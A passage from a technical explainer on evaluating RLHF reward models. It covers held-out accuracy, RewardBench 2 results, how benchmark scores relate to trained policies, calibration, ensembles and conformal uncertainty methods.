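The last row uses the bottom of a response's range as its score, so a response that is good by one standard and terrible by the other gets a low score. This roughly halved the failures compared with a single score but lowered accuracy by two points. Using the average of the range gave no protection. Someone therefore has to decide how cautious the scoring rule should be, and a cautious rule will also mark down responses that are merely controversial.

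When a reward model predicts an average score and a spread for each response, developers can use the spread as a sign that they have mixed different standards. The predicted averages accounted for 89% of the variation in scores with helpfulness labels alone and 77% with harmlessness labels alone, but only 53% with both. This version of the model can't represent majority cycles, however, because the response with the higher average always has a probability above 50% of being preferred.

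### Separate scores for each group

The most direct approach is to fit a separate score for each group of people or labelling standard. In the table, the model fitted only to harmlessness labels preferred the harmful answer just 3.7% of the time, but it judged helpfulness no better than chance, so a developer would also need a model fitted to helpfulness labels.

Separate scores require a record of who gave each label or which instructions they followed. Without that record, comparisons may not be enough to recover the missing information. A 60% majority could come from two groups with fixed opposite opinions or from one group of undecided people. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a survey, cites a proof that pairwise preferences can't identify hidden types of labeller and that rankings of three or more responses are necessary. Each group's scores will also be less accurate than those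 of a model fitted to the whole dataset, because each group supplies only part of the labels.

The groups' scores then have to be combined. Each model has its own offsets and unit, and a group whose members agree will have larger score gaps than a divided group, even if its members care less about the outcome. Adding the scores would give the united group more influence for no good reason. A developer could instead require a minimum score for every group, but this needs a meaningful zero for each one, which comparisons within prompts don't provide.

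## Testing whether the model ranks responses correctly

### Held-out accuracy

The order of two responses to the same prompt doesn't depend on the offset or unit of the scores, so it is the easiest part of a reward model's output to test. The usual measure is held-out accuracy. This is the share of comparisons outside the training data in which the preferred response gets the higher score, and random guessing would give 50%.

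The test prompts should not appear in training. Suppose someone ranks four responses and a developer splits the six resulting pairs at random. The test set may then contain A against C when the model has already trained on A over B and B over C, and remembering those two results is enough to get the third right. Repeated questions cause the same problem. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) grouped comparisons whose last user message was the same apart from capitals and spacing, and put each group entirely in training or entirely in development. This matching would miss paraphrased questions. The paper also removed overlaps with its planned benchmarks. It had 95,017 comparisons for training and 1,838 for development.

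Even a perfect model can't reach 100% accuracy, because people disagree. It does best by picking the majority's choice in every pair. If people agree 73% of the time and all pairs are equally difficult, the earlier estimate of label errors implies that 16% of labels go against the majority, so the ceiling is 84%. People would have the same agreement rate if they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest, but the ceiling would then be only 73%. Any other mixture gives a ceiling between these two values, so the agreement rate is the lowest the ceiling can be.

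InstructGPT's reward models had a held-out accuracy of 69.6%, and its contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. With that level of agreement, the highest accuracy any model could reach was somewhere between 73% and 84%, so the reward models may have been anywhere from 3 to 14 points below it. Having ten people label each of a few hundred of the pairs would narrow this range.

Label errors also make models look more alike. If 16% of labels are wrong at random, a true difference of 5 points between two models shrinks to 3.4.

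Sampling error comes on top of this. With accuracy $a$ on $n$ independent pairs, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}.$$

An accuracy of 75% measured on 500 pairs has a standard error of 1.9 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 4 points either way. Halving that interval takes 2,000 pairs. If several pairs share a prompt, it is safer to use the number of prompts as the sample size than the number of pairs.

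Two models can be compared more precisely when they are tested on the same pairs, because only the pairs on which they disagree matter. Suppose one model gets 75% of 500 pairs right and the other gets 77%. If they disagree on 60 pairs and the better model is right on 35 of them, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time. If they disagree on only 20 and the better model is right on 15, chance would do so 4% of the time. The difference in accuracy is 2 points in both cases, so it's worth publishing the results for each pair as well as the totals.

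### RewardBench 2

Most developers also use public benchmarks. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) launched the first one for reward models, *RewardBench*, in March 2024. It covers chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. Some of its response pairs are very easy. According to the leaderboard's documentation on Hugging Face, 100 of them pair a response from a great model with one from a poor model, and in those the better response is on average three and a half times as long. The best reward models now score about 95%. Ai2 has frozen the leaderboard and warns that developers unintentionally trained many of the top models on data that overlaps with the test.

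*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the first benchmark with a harder test of 1,865 prompts. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people typed into a chatbot, and the responses come from 20 language models and some human writers. Models that do well on the first benchmark score about 20 points lower on this one.

| Domain | Prompts | How the responses differ | How the team checked them |
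|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Three contain factual errors, some of them deliberate | Two language models had to agree |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | Only one obeys a constraint such as "Answer without the letter u" | A program tested the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Only one is correct | Majority vote, then a person |
| Safety | 450 | One declines the request and three comply | Rubrics and human annotators |
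| Focus | 495 | Three answer a slightly altered question | People checked the method, not every case |
| Ties | 102 | Several are correct and the others are wrong | People checked each one |

In the first five domains, the model gets a prompt right only if it scores the correct response higher than all three wrong ones, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Luce's formula roughly converts accuracy on pairs to accuracy on sets of four. If the correct response beats each wrong one 90% of the time, or with odds of 9 to 1, it ranks first of the four with probability 9/(9 + 3), or 75%.

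The Ties domain uses questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. One part of the score is whether every correct answer scores above every wrong one. The other is whether the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best and worst correct ones. If red scores 3, green 2.6 and brown 1, the model passes both parts. If red scores 5, green 2 and brown 1, the order is still right, but the model fails the second part because the gap between red and green is 3 and the gap between green and brown is only 1. Neither part depends on the offset or unit of the model's scores.

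The final score is an unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 160 prompts on instructions count as much as the 495 on focus. This makes the score noisier than an average taken over all 1,865 prompts. For the top scalar model below, the 95% interval is about ±7 points on instructions and, assuming the Ties score varies roughly as an accuracy does, about ±2 points on the final score.

The table shows results from Malik and colleagues and a newer result from *Open Rubric System* (2026), which gives a language model criteria adapted to each pair of responses. Scalar models are ordinary reward models, and judges are language models that write a verdict or a rating.

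| Model | Type | Factuality | Instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b with rubrics | Judge | 96.0 | 54.0 | 91.8 | 94.8 | 77.7 | 99.9 | 85.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1, 8B) | Scalar | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 | 81.2 | 84.1 |
| LMUnit (Qwen2.5, 72B) | Judge | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 | 90.1 | 82.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Judge | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 | 81.1 | 79.5 |
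| INF-ORM (Llama 3.1, 70B) | Scalar | 74.1 | 41.9 | 69.9 | 96.4 | 90.3 | 86.2 | 76.5 |

*Skill-RM* (June 2026) found that the Skywork model, from the family fitted to 26 million comparisons, was still the best scalar model in its comparison. Reward models can still improve, especially on precise instructions. Stanford AIMS Lab's database entry *RewardBench 2* covers 188 models and marks the benchmark as not saturated.

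Malik and colleagues also trained reward models to see what affects the score. For every backbone, training on two datasets combined worked better than training on either one alone. The Skywork data helped most with focus and safety, and data from Ai2's Tulu project helped with factuality. In maths the backbone mattered most, and reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model outperformed some built on 70-billion-parameter Llama models. Eight of their 18 best models had trained for two epochs, so the usual advice to stop after one isn't a firm rule.

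### Scalar models against language-model judges

The top two averages in the table are within sampling error of each other, but the gap between the two models varies a lot by domain. The judge is much better at facts and maths, where it helps to work through the answer, and 21 points worse on focus. On JudgeBench, which asks for the correct answer to hard questions about knowledge, reasoning, maths and code, the judge scores 93.3 and the Skywork model 80.0. On RM-Bench, which varies the style of the responses, they score about the same (91.7 and 92.8). However, the judge has 15 times as many parameters as the Skywork model.

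*Human-AI Curation Synergy*, the conference version of the Skywork paper, reports that its scalar models outperformed generative reward models on seven benchmarks. That was probably true of the generative models it tested. In *Skill-RM*'s comparison, the same Skywork model averaged 85.6 over three benchmarks and GPT-4o averaged 65.9, but GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its score is little evidence of what a current model can do.

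*On Cost-Effective LLM-as-a-Judge Improvement Techniques* (Lail and Markham, 2026) tested more recent judges on RewardBench 2 without the Ties domain. GPT-5.4 rated each response from 1 to 10 and got 71.7% of prompts right. Averaging eight ratings per response raised this to 81.5%, and adding one sentence on what to look for in each prompt's domain raised it to 83.6%. The best result, 85.8%, came from a smaller model with the same two changes.

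Much of the improvement seems to come from breaking ties. With one rating per response, 20.4% of prompts ended in a tie, which counted as wrong, and averaging cut that to 4.5%. A scalar model's scores almost never tie, so it rarely loses accuracy this way. If every prompt in these five domains counts equally, the Skywork model averages about 89%, higher than any of these judges. But Lail and Markham turned off the judges' reasoning, which probably lowered the judges' accuracy, at least in maths.

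Judges' results also depend heavily on the prompt. Wang, Wu and colleagues got 51% on JudgeBench from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 with the benchmark's official prompt, whereas *Open Rubric System* reports 89.5% with the same backbone and its own rubrics. The two evaluations may count ties and failed answers differently. Judges that read two responses together may favour the first one, so *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test set for legal work, runs each judge twice with the order swapped and averages the results.

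Scalar models are still much faster because they don't generate text. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model that can either pick a response with its first token or reason before deciding. Reasoning increased the time per decision from 0.12 to 27 seconds and raised accuracy from 65.1% to 72.4% on JudgeBench and from 87.5% to 91.9% on the first RewardBench.

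On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected the quick choice in 26% of all cases but replaced a right choice with a wrong one in another 18%. Reasoning only when the quick choice was uncertain gave about the same accuracy as always reasoning and took 27% less time on average. The quick mode reads both responses at once, so it isn't quite a scalar model, but it takes about as much compute to run.

Wang, Wu and colleagues found that a judge that writes its own rubrics took about 40 times as long as scalar models of similar size on RM-Bench, but only four to five times as long on a set of real education conversations.

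That cost matters more as the number of judgements grows. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) compared judges with human graders on 200 proofs. Claude Opus 4.7 matched the human pass or fail verdict 85.5% of the time at 16 cents a proof. The open model gpt-oss-120b matched it at least as often at 0.16 cents a proof. Opus was somewhat better at ranking the proofs in the same order as the graders, which is closer to what a reward model has to do. A million judgements, a plausible number for reinforcement learning, would cost about $160,000 with Opus and $1,600 with gpt-oss-120b.

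Cheap judges are sometimes less accurate than expensive ones. *OSReward* (2026) tests how well judges can tell whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. On its hard cases, Claude Opus 4.8 got 69.7% right and cost about $100 for the full set, while the best judge costing under $3 got 57.0%. *OSReward* concludes that strong judges are too expensive for training and presents its own reward model instead. But a strong judge is affordable for a few thousand comparisons between AI models, and is often the better choice.

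### Whether benchmark accuracy predicts usefulness

A reward model's benchmark score predicts how well it performs in best-of-N selection, at least for moderate N. Malik and colleagues used one policy, Tulu 3 8B, to generate 16 responses to each prompt from seven standard tests of maths, coding, knowledge, reasoning and instruction following. They then used each of 113 reward models to select the best response to each prompt. A reward model's average score on RewardBench 2 correlated at 0.87 with how well its selected responses scored on the tests. The factuality domain was the best single predictor, and the maths domain predicted results in both maths and coding. The Focus and Ties domains were less predictive, possibly because none of the seven tests measures those skills.

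The 113 models range from poor to excellent, which makes a high correlation easier to get. The correlation could be much lower among the ten best, which are the ones a developer would choose between. All the responses also came from one policy, and picking the best of 16 is a much easier test than picking the best of thousands.

The results for reinforcement learning are less encouraging. Malik and colleagues trained the same policy against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests before training. Weak reward models produced weaker policies, but among those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 on RewardBench 2, a higher score did not measurably improve the trained policy, which averaged near 60. The researchers reported the best checkpoint from each run, which hides any decline later in training.

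Some reward models with the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. These models had started from Llama 3.1 Instruct, whereas the policy and the successful reward models came from the Tulu line, though both lines descend from the same base model. Changing the strength of the KL penalty didn't fix the problem. Results were also worse when a reward model's training prompts differed from those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to use a top reward model's recipe to train one from their own policy's line, instead of downloading the finished model.

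*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) had earlier found that a higher score on the first RewardBench could even predict a worse trained model. The experiment used nine reward models that did well on that benchmark. Each one scored 16 responses from Llama 3.1 8B to each of 8,000 prompts, and the team paired its top-scoring response to each prompt with a randomly chosen one. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs, using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from pairs without reinforcement learning. Visitors to Chatbot Arena cast 12,190 votes on the trained models' responses.

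The best of the nine policies ended 38 points above the original on Chatbot Arena's scale, or about 55% of votes against it. Four ended slightly below the original, though within the margin of error. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with these outcomes. All nine reward models had scored near the top of that benchmark, so the correlation shows only that it had stopped being useful for choosing among good models.

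Frick and colleagues' benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, contains 16,038 Chatbot Arena votes on responses from 20 language models, and 2,555 prompts from tests with checkable answers, each with 32 responses from a single language model. Plain accuracy on the human votes best predicted the results of policies trained with the reward models, with a correlation of 0.77. Agreement on the overall ranking of the 20 language models barely predicted them. A reward model can rank language models well despite errors on individual pairs, because those errors average out, but training relies on its judgments of individual pairs.

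They also found that a reward model's scores in its weaker categories predicted results better than its average score did, with a correlation of up to 0.80. They argue that this is because training can exploit any domain where the reward model is weak. That seems plausible, but the correlations are based on only nine policies. The 95% interval around a correlation of 0.77 runs from about 0.2 to 0.95, and the researchers tried a dozen metrics in several categories, so some would correlate well by chance. The absolute accuracies are also modest. The best scalar model agreed with 66.6% of the votes, and the best combination of judges with 68.6%.

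### Why an accurate model can teach slowly

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason why accuracy isn't enough for reinforcement learning. According to Malik and colleagues' summary of the finding, results also depend on how much the scores vary across the policy's own responses to a prompt. Accuracy doesn't measure this variation, because it counts a correctly ordered pair as a full success even if the scores differ by only 0.01.

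A case with two responses shows how this works. Suppose the policy writes response A with probability $p$ and response B otherwise. Its average score is $p\,r_A + (1-p)\,r_B$. Training adjusts the log-odds of writing A, and the slope of the average score with respect to those log-odds is

$$p(1-p)(r_A - r_B) = \sqrt{p(1-p)} \times \text{(standard deviation of the scores)}.$$

If the scores hardly vary, the slope is close to zero and the policy hardly changes, even if the reward model always ranks the responses correctly. For example, when $p = 0.5$, a reward model that is always right but gives score gaps of 0.1 has a slope of 0.025 towards the better response. One that gives gaps of 2 but is right on only 80% of prompts has an average slope of 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.2) = 0.3. The less accurate model improves the policy 12 times as fast at first, though it makes the responses to a fifth of the prompts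 worse.

If the gaps are small everywhere, a developer can multiply all the scores by 20, which has the same effect on the best policy as weakening the KL penalty. Some algorithms rescale scores automatically. For example, the one Wu and colleagues use divides the scores for each prompt by their standard deviation. But rescaling can't add information. If the reward model can't distinguish between this policy's responses, the small gaps may be mostly noise, which rescaling would also enlarge.

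A benchmark can easily miss this problem. The responses in RewardBench 2 come from many sources and some contain deliberate errors, whereas the responses in a training run all come from one policy and may be very similar. This might also partly explain why reward models from another line did badly, but testing that would require measuring the spread of their scores on the policy's responses.

### Choosing a test set

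A reward model that scores well on a public benchmark may not do well in a specific use. Wang, Wu and colleagues had teachers choose between responses in 1,000 pairs from real educational applications. An older Skywork reward model that gets 71.5% on RewardBench 2 agreed with the teachers on 56.5% of these pairs, and another reward model, ArmoRM, fell from 65.4% to 53.6%. Guessing gives 25% on most of RewardBench 2 but 50% here, so the decline relative to chance is larger than the raw scores suggest. A public benchmark is a reasonable way to draw up a shortlist, but the final choice needs a test closer to the actual work, which a developer can build as follows.

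1. Collect prompts from the intended use and group repeated questions. Keep all of them out of training.
2. Generate responses with the policies that the reward model will score. For best-of-N or reinforcement learning, this means several responses from one policy to each prompt. For comparing AI models, it means responses from each of those models.
3. Get labels from the people whose preferences matter, or use answers that a program can check. Have several people label some of the same pairs, to estimate the ceiling.
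4. Decide how small a difference has to show up. At 75% accuracy, an interval of 4 points either way takes about 450 pairs, and 2 points takes about 1,800, with one pair per prompt.
5. Measure what the use requires. For best-of-N, check how good the top-scoring response is at the N you plan to use. For reinforcement learning, look at accuracy in the weakest category and at the spread of scores within each prompt, then do a short training run with the real policy and have people judge the result.

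## Testing how far the score gaps can be trusted

A reward model can rank every pair correctly and still give misleading score gaps. The size of the gap matters to anyone who uses it to report that 88% of people would prefer a new system's answer, or to decide which cases are doubtful enough to send to a human judge. The gaps are miscalibrated if the percentages they predict don't match how often people choose each response. Part of a gap may also be due to chance in training, in which case retraining the model on the same data would give a different gap.

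### Reliability diagrams and calibration error

To test calibration, a developer groups comparisons from outside the training set by the model's predicted probability that people will choose the higher-scoring response. The developer then calculates how often people chose that response in each group. A reliability diagram plots these observed shares against the predictions. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and an overconfident model's points fall below it.

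The expected calibration error reduces the diagram to one number, the average distance from the diagonal:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\text{observed}_b - \text{predicted}_b\big|,$$

where $n_b$ of the $n$ pairs fall in group $b$. The table gives an invented example with 1,000 pairs.

| Score gap | Pairs | Predicted | Observed | Predicted after halving the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
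| 0.4 | 300 | 60% | 55% | 55% |
| 1 | 300 | 73% | 62% | 62% |
| 2 | 300 | 88% | 73% | 73% |
| 4 | 100 | 98% | 88% | 88% |

The calibration error is about 10 percentage points. A score gap of 2 implies that the higher-scoring response should win 88% of the time, but it wins only 73% of the time, the rate expected for a gap of 1. Dividing every score by 2 corrects the prediction for this group and the other three. This doesn't change the ranking, so the model's accuracy stays at 66% of pairs.

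The divisor is called a temperature. Developers usually choose the value that gives the lowest Bradley-Terry loss on a set of labelled pairs, then check the result on other pairs. This method corrects some common causes of overconfidence well. For example, training on the majority vote of three people makes the score gaps larger than the gaps that fit single votes, by a factor of 1.5 where 60% of people agree and 1.6 where 90% do. Because these factors are so similar, one divisor corrects nearly all of the error.

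Dividing every gap by the same number can't correct gaps that are too small for some prompts and too large for others. Suppose that, at a gap of 1, 85% of people prefer the higher-scoring of two jokes, but 61% prefer the higher-scoring of two legal answers. With equal numbers of each, the diagram shows 73%, as predicted, even though the prediction is 12 points too low for jokes and 12 points too high for legal answers. A separate diagram for each kind of prompt would show these errors.

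A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful. A model that gives every response the same score and breaks ties at random predicts 50% for every pair and is right 50% of the time, so it is calibrated but can't tell which response is better. Even a perfectly calibrated model has some measured error, because the share of correct predictions in each group varies by chance. With 1,000 pairs split evenly into ten groups, chance alone contributes about 3 percentage points.

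### Whose choices the percentages describe

A reward model is calibrated only for a particular population of labellers and kind of data. *Labels have Human Values* (2026) accounts for the population by learning a separate temperature for each group of people with shared values, so the same score gap predicts a larger majority in a group whose members agree than in one whose members don't.

Calibration to people's choices is also different from calibration to the truth. If 70% of labellers miss an error and prefer the wrong answer, a reward model calibrated to their choices gives that answer a 70% chance of being preferred. If 73% of people pick the right answer in each pair of a test, but the test always counts the right answer as the winner, a model that correctly predicts 73% will look underconfident by 27 points.

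*Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026), the widest survey of reward models so far, applies a test of that kind to the Bradley-Terry models on the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, leaving out the Ties domain. For each prompt, it converts a model's scores for the four responses into probabilities that each is the best. It then sorts all the probabilities into ten bins and compares the probabilities in each bin with how often those responses were the benchmark's correct ones.

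Models with lower calibration error tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect, so a developer can't infer a model's calibration from the leaderboard. Part of the correlation may be arithmetic. If most models are overconfident and have score gaps of similar size, a model that is right more often will have an accuracy closer to the probabilities it predicts. Low calibration error doesn't require accuracy, though, since a model that gave all four responses equal scores would predict 25% for each and have no calibration error.

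The link was strongest for the focus and safety domains and weakest for maths and precise instructions. Thies and colleagues suggest this is because quality varies more gradually in focus and safety, whereas one small mistake makes a maths answer wrong. Sample size could also explain some of the difference, since maths and precise instructions have fewer than 200 prompts each and the other two have at least 450.

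How far these results can be trusted depends partly on a formula in the appendix, which gives each response's probability as its score divided by the sum of the four scores. Bradley-Terry scores are logarithms, so the formula should use their exponentials. With scores of 2, 1, 1 and 1, the exponentials give the top response 48%, and adding 10 to every score makes no difference. Dividing the raw scores gives 40%, which falls to 27% after adding 10. Presumably the calculation used exponentials and the printed formula is a simplification. If not, the calibration errors depend partly on arbitrary offsets in the scores.

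Calibration on pairs doesn't guarantee calibration on larger sets. In a case adapted from Thies and colleagues, a third of people rank three responses A, B, C, another third rank them C, B, A, and the rest are split equally among the other four orders. People then split evenly on every pair, so equal scores predict all the pairs perfectly. Equal scores also predict that one person in three ranks B first, but only one in six does. A developer who wants to know how often people would rank the best-of-four winner first among the four responses should test that directly.

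### Using the gap as a measure of confidence

Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WILDREWARD*, tested whether the gap can identify doubtful cases. Their reward model is not a Bradley-Terry model. It learned from 186,000 responses in real chats, which a language model had sorted into four levels of satisfaction according to what the user wrote next. To convert a gap between two scores into a confidence, the team used

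$$\text{confidence} = \sigma(a \times \text{gap} + b),$$

a method called Platt scaling. They fitted $a$ and $b$ on half the pairs in one part of the RM-Bench benchmark and tested the result on the other half. (For a Bradley-Terry model $b$ should be 0, since otherwise two responses with equal scores would not get 50%.)

The calibration error was 2.76%, compared with 8.81% for the older reward model ArmoRM. The comparison is fair only if the team rescaled ArmoRM's score gaps in the same way. The test conditions were also favourable, because the pairs used for fitting and testing came from the same benchmark.

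The reward model was more accurate on pairs with large score gaps. Its accuracy was 77% or 78% on all the pairs, depending on the size of the model, but 87% on the pairs with a gap above 0.2 on a scale from 1 to 4, which made up about half of the total. Accuracy on the other half must therefore have been around 70% or slightly lower. A developer could accept the reward model's choice when the gap is above 0.2 and pay for a stronger judge on the rest.

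Peng and colleagues also compared scores across prompts, using 948 chat responses that users had either welcomed or complained about. Their model separated the two groups better than several Bradley-Terry models did. We would expect this from the argument about offsets, but their model also had an advantage because the test labels were produced in much the same way as its training data.

### Calibration on unfamiliar responses

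A temperature that works on one kind of data may fail on another. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested a small open reward model whose training data included English summaries. They machine-translated the test prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German.

| What they translated | Accuracy | Calibration error |
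|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Prompts | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| Responses | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Both | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Unfamiliar responses hurt performance much more than unfamiliar prompts did. Accuracy was nearly 7 points lower on the pairs with translated responses than on the English pairs. If all of the calibration error was overconfidence, average confidence fell only from about 87% to 86%, so a temperature fitted on the English pairs would have been too low for the translated ones.

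The team also damaged the text gradually by inserting, deleting and replacing random words. At first accuracy fell faster than confidence. With heavier damage, confidence fell too, and calibration ended up better than on the original text. This makes sense, because a prediction close to 50% is right when both responses are nearly random words. The researchers warn that the original human preferences may no longer apply to such text. Overconfidence was greatest on text that was only somewhat unfamiliar. Responses from a newly trained policy may well be similarly unfamiliar, so calibration needs checking again on them, particularly at the top of the score range.

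The experiment used one small model in 2023, so the size of the errors is a poor guide to current models, but their pattern seems more likely to hold.

LeVine and colleagues tried to detect unfamiliar pairs from the scores alone, using $-\log(e^{r_A} + e^{r_B})$. Given one pair with translated responses and one in English, this measure identified the translated pair 73% of the time. But the measure depends on the offset, so it might not work for another reward model.

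### Disagreement between retrained copies

A prediction of 50% can mean that people are evenly split or that the training data don't show which response they prefer. Training several copies of the model helps to tell these apart. If ten copies all give a gap close to 0, an even split is plausible. If five give a gap of 3 and five give −3, the average is still 0, but the sign of the gap depends on chance differences between training runs.

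*Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan) measured how much ten identically trained reward models disagreed about the same responses from the first RewardBench. The scores were on a scale of 1 to 20. The table gives the median variance across the ten models for the better response's score and for the gap between the better and worse responses' scores.

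| Category | Variance of the score | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 1.38 |
| Harder chat | 4.53 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 0.01 |

A variance of 4 is a standard deviation of 2 points, so a single score varies a lot from copy to copy. Most of this variation comes from offsets, which shift both responses' scores equally and so cancel in the gap. If the errors in the two scores were independent, the gap's variance would be about twice that of either score, but it is far smaller. Offsets don't explain all the variation, because the gap for a typical chat pair still has a standard deviation of about 1.2. If the average gap is 1, copies within one standard deviation of it give the response with the higher average score anywhere from a 46% to a 90% chance of being preferred.

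The near-zero figure for reasoning has to be compared with the size of the score gap, which may also be small. If two solutions differ by a single digit, the backbone may give them almost the same internal state, and every copy will then score them almost equally, whether or not it ranks the correct one higher.

The ten models share a backbone, although the paper describes them as independently trained. The team first trained one reward model with 2 billion parameters on about 50,000 comparisons. They then froze the backbone, added nine more linear layers, and trained only the ten layers. Each new layer started from its own random weights, which would account for the large differences in offset. Ten models with separately trained backbones would probably disagree more about the score gaps.

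Eisenstein and colleagues went further and varied the pretraining, the first stage in which a language model learns from ordinary text. They pretrained five models from scratch that differed only in the random seed, which determined the starting weights and the sample of text. From each, they trained five reward models, again with different seeds. This gave them 25 reward models per task at each of three sizes, up to 3 billion parameters.

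The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out comparisons. At the largest size, they averaged 71.4% on summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on helpfulness (standard deviation 0.6). But when two models with different pretraining each picked the best of the same 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Two good responses may be nearly equal in quality, so a different choice isn't necessarily a mistake.

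The scores of the winning responses are stronger evidence. A reward model's score for its own winner is biased upward because the winner is the response it scored highest, so the fair comparison is between models that were not used to select it. Among these, models that shared the selecting model's pretraining scored its winners clearly higher than models with different pretraining did, and larger models showed the same difference. Models with the same pretraining therefore share some errors, and comparing only those models would hide them.

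Agreement between the reward models fell further on responses that a policy produced during reinforcement learning. It fell most with a weak KL penalty and between models with different pretraining. The researchers call this problem underspecification, meaning that many reward models fit the training data equally well but behave differently on new kinds of input. All 25 models have a held-out accuracy of 71%, so that accuracy can't be used to choose which of them to trust on those inputs.

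### Ensembles

A group of copies used together is called an ensemble. The average of their scores is usually a little more accurate than one model's score, and a wide spread is a sign that the average may be unreliable. Researchers also use ensembles to reduce overoptimisation. The true gap may still lie outside the spread. The spread is a good guide only if the copies make different errors, and having many copies is little evidence that they do.

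*RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of such methods, describes a common way to turn the spread into bounds. Each score gets an interval, and the lowest plausible gap is the bottom of A's interval minus the top of B's. Suppose A averages 5 and B averages 2, each with a standard deviation of 2. Intervals of one standard deviation either way allow gaps from −1 to 7, or probabilities from 27% to 99.9%. But if most of that variation is an offset that shifts both scores in a copy equally, and the gap has a standard deviation of only 0.5, the range is 2.5 to 3.5, or 92% to 97%. Calculating the gap within each copy before measuring the spread is better because the offset cancels. *RewardUQ* reduces the problem by training its ensembles with a centring penalty.

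The test of the bounds penalises a lower bound above the observed preference frequency or an upper bound below it. Bounds of 0% and 100% would never be penalised, so the test also counts how often a model is confident and right, and how often it is confident and wrong. The backbone's size and starting point affected the results most. Many earlier studies started from general-purpose language models, and would probably have done better with models already tuned for reward modelling.

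### A Bayesian last layer

The cheaper Bayesian approach keeps one backbone and treats only the weights $w$ of the final linear layer as uncertain. It starts from a normal distribution over possible weights and uses the comparisons to narrow it. With $\Delta h$ for the difference between the two responses' internal states, the variance of the gap is approximately

$$\Delta h^\top \Big(cI + \sum_i p_i(1-p_i)\,\Delta h_i \Delta h_i^\top\Big)^{-1} \Delta h,$$

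where $I$ is the identity matrix, the sum runs over the training pairs, $p_i$ is the predicted probability for pair $i$, and $c$ sets how narrow the starting distribution is. Offsets cause no trouble because the formula uses only differences between responses.

Suppose that one entry of $h$ records whether an answer contains a joke, and that 100 training pairs differ only in that entry, by 1, with predictions near 50%. If $c = 1$, these pairs add 25 to the starting value of 1, so the standard deviation of the score gap due to a joke is $1/\sqrt{26}$, or 0.20. If people never compared an answer with a joke against one without, the standard deviation stays at 1. The method can therefore detect gaps in coverage caused by low connectivity, which held-out accuracy can miss.

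The method's probabilities are right if the starting distribution is reasonable, the Bradley-Terry formula holds, and the backbone's internal states contain the information needed to judge the responses. The last assumption is the most doubtful. If the backbone produces the same internal state for a correct proof and an incorrect one, the difference $\Delta h$ is zero and the method assigns probability 1 to a score gap of zero.

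### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a firmer guarantee and doesn't require a correct model. Suppose we have 99 new responses with known ratings and a network that predicts ratings. We calculate the size of the network's error on each and take the 90th smallest, say 0.8. The interval for the next response is its predicted rating plus or minus 0.8. If that response comes from the same source as the other 99, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest and therefore within the interval.

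This assumption, called exchangeability, means that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their probabilities. A change of policy breaks it. The 90% is also an average over all cases, so coverage could be 98% on jokes and 70% on legal answers. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), a study of AI judges for images and text, explains that setting a separate error limit for each group gives each group its own guarantee. This requires enough labelled cases in every group.

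A guarantee for every individual response needs much stronger assumptions than a guarantee on average. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026), which predicts an interval for each reward, proves average coverage from exchangeability alone. To prove coverage at each prompt and response, it also assumes that the network closely approximates the true distribution of rewards and that this distribution has a single peak, but if we already knew both, we would need the guarantee less.

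Nobody observes the true score gap in a comparison, so conformal prediction can directly cover only the outcome, by returning "A wins", "B wins" or "either". If people prefer A to B by 73 to 27, "A wins" is right only 73% of the time, so a method with a 90% guarantee will often return "either" on close pairs.

*LatentCP-DPO* (2026) uses these outcomes to estimate a range for the score gap. It keeps every gap for which the Bradley-Terry formula gives the predicted set of outcomes at least a required probability. If the set is "A wins" and the required probability is 80%, it keeps all gaps above 1.39. If the set is "either", every gap qualifies and the result is uninformative. The guarantee now depends on the Bradley-Terry formula as well as on exchangeability. If preferences form a cycle, there are no true gaps for the method to cover.

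### Errors that every copy shares

Write the gap that copy $k$ gives as

$$\text{gap}_k = \text{true gap} + s + e_k,$$

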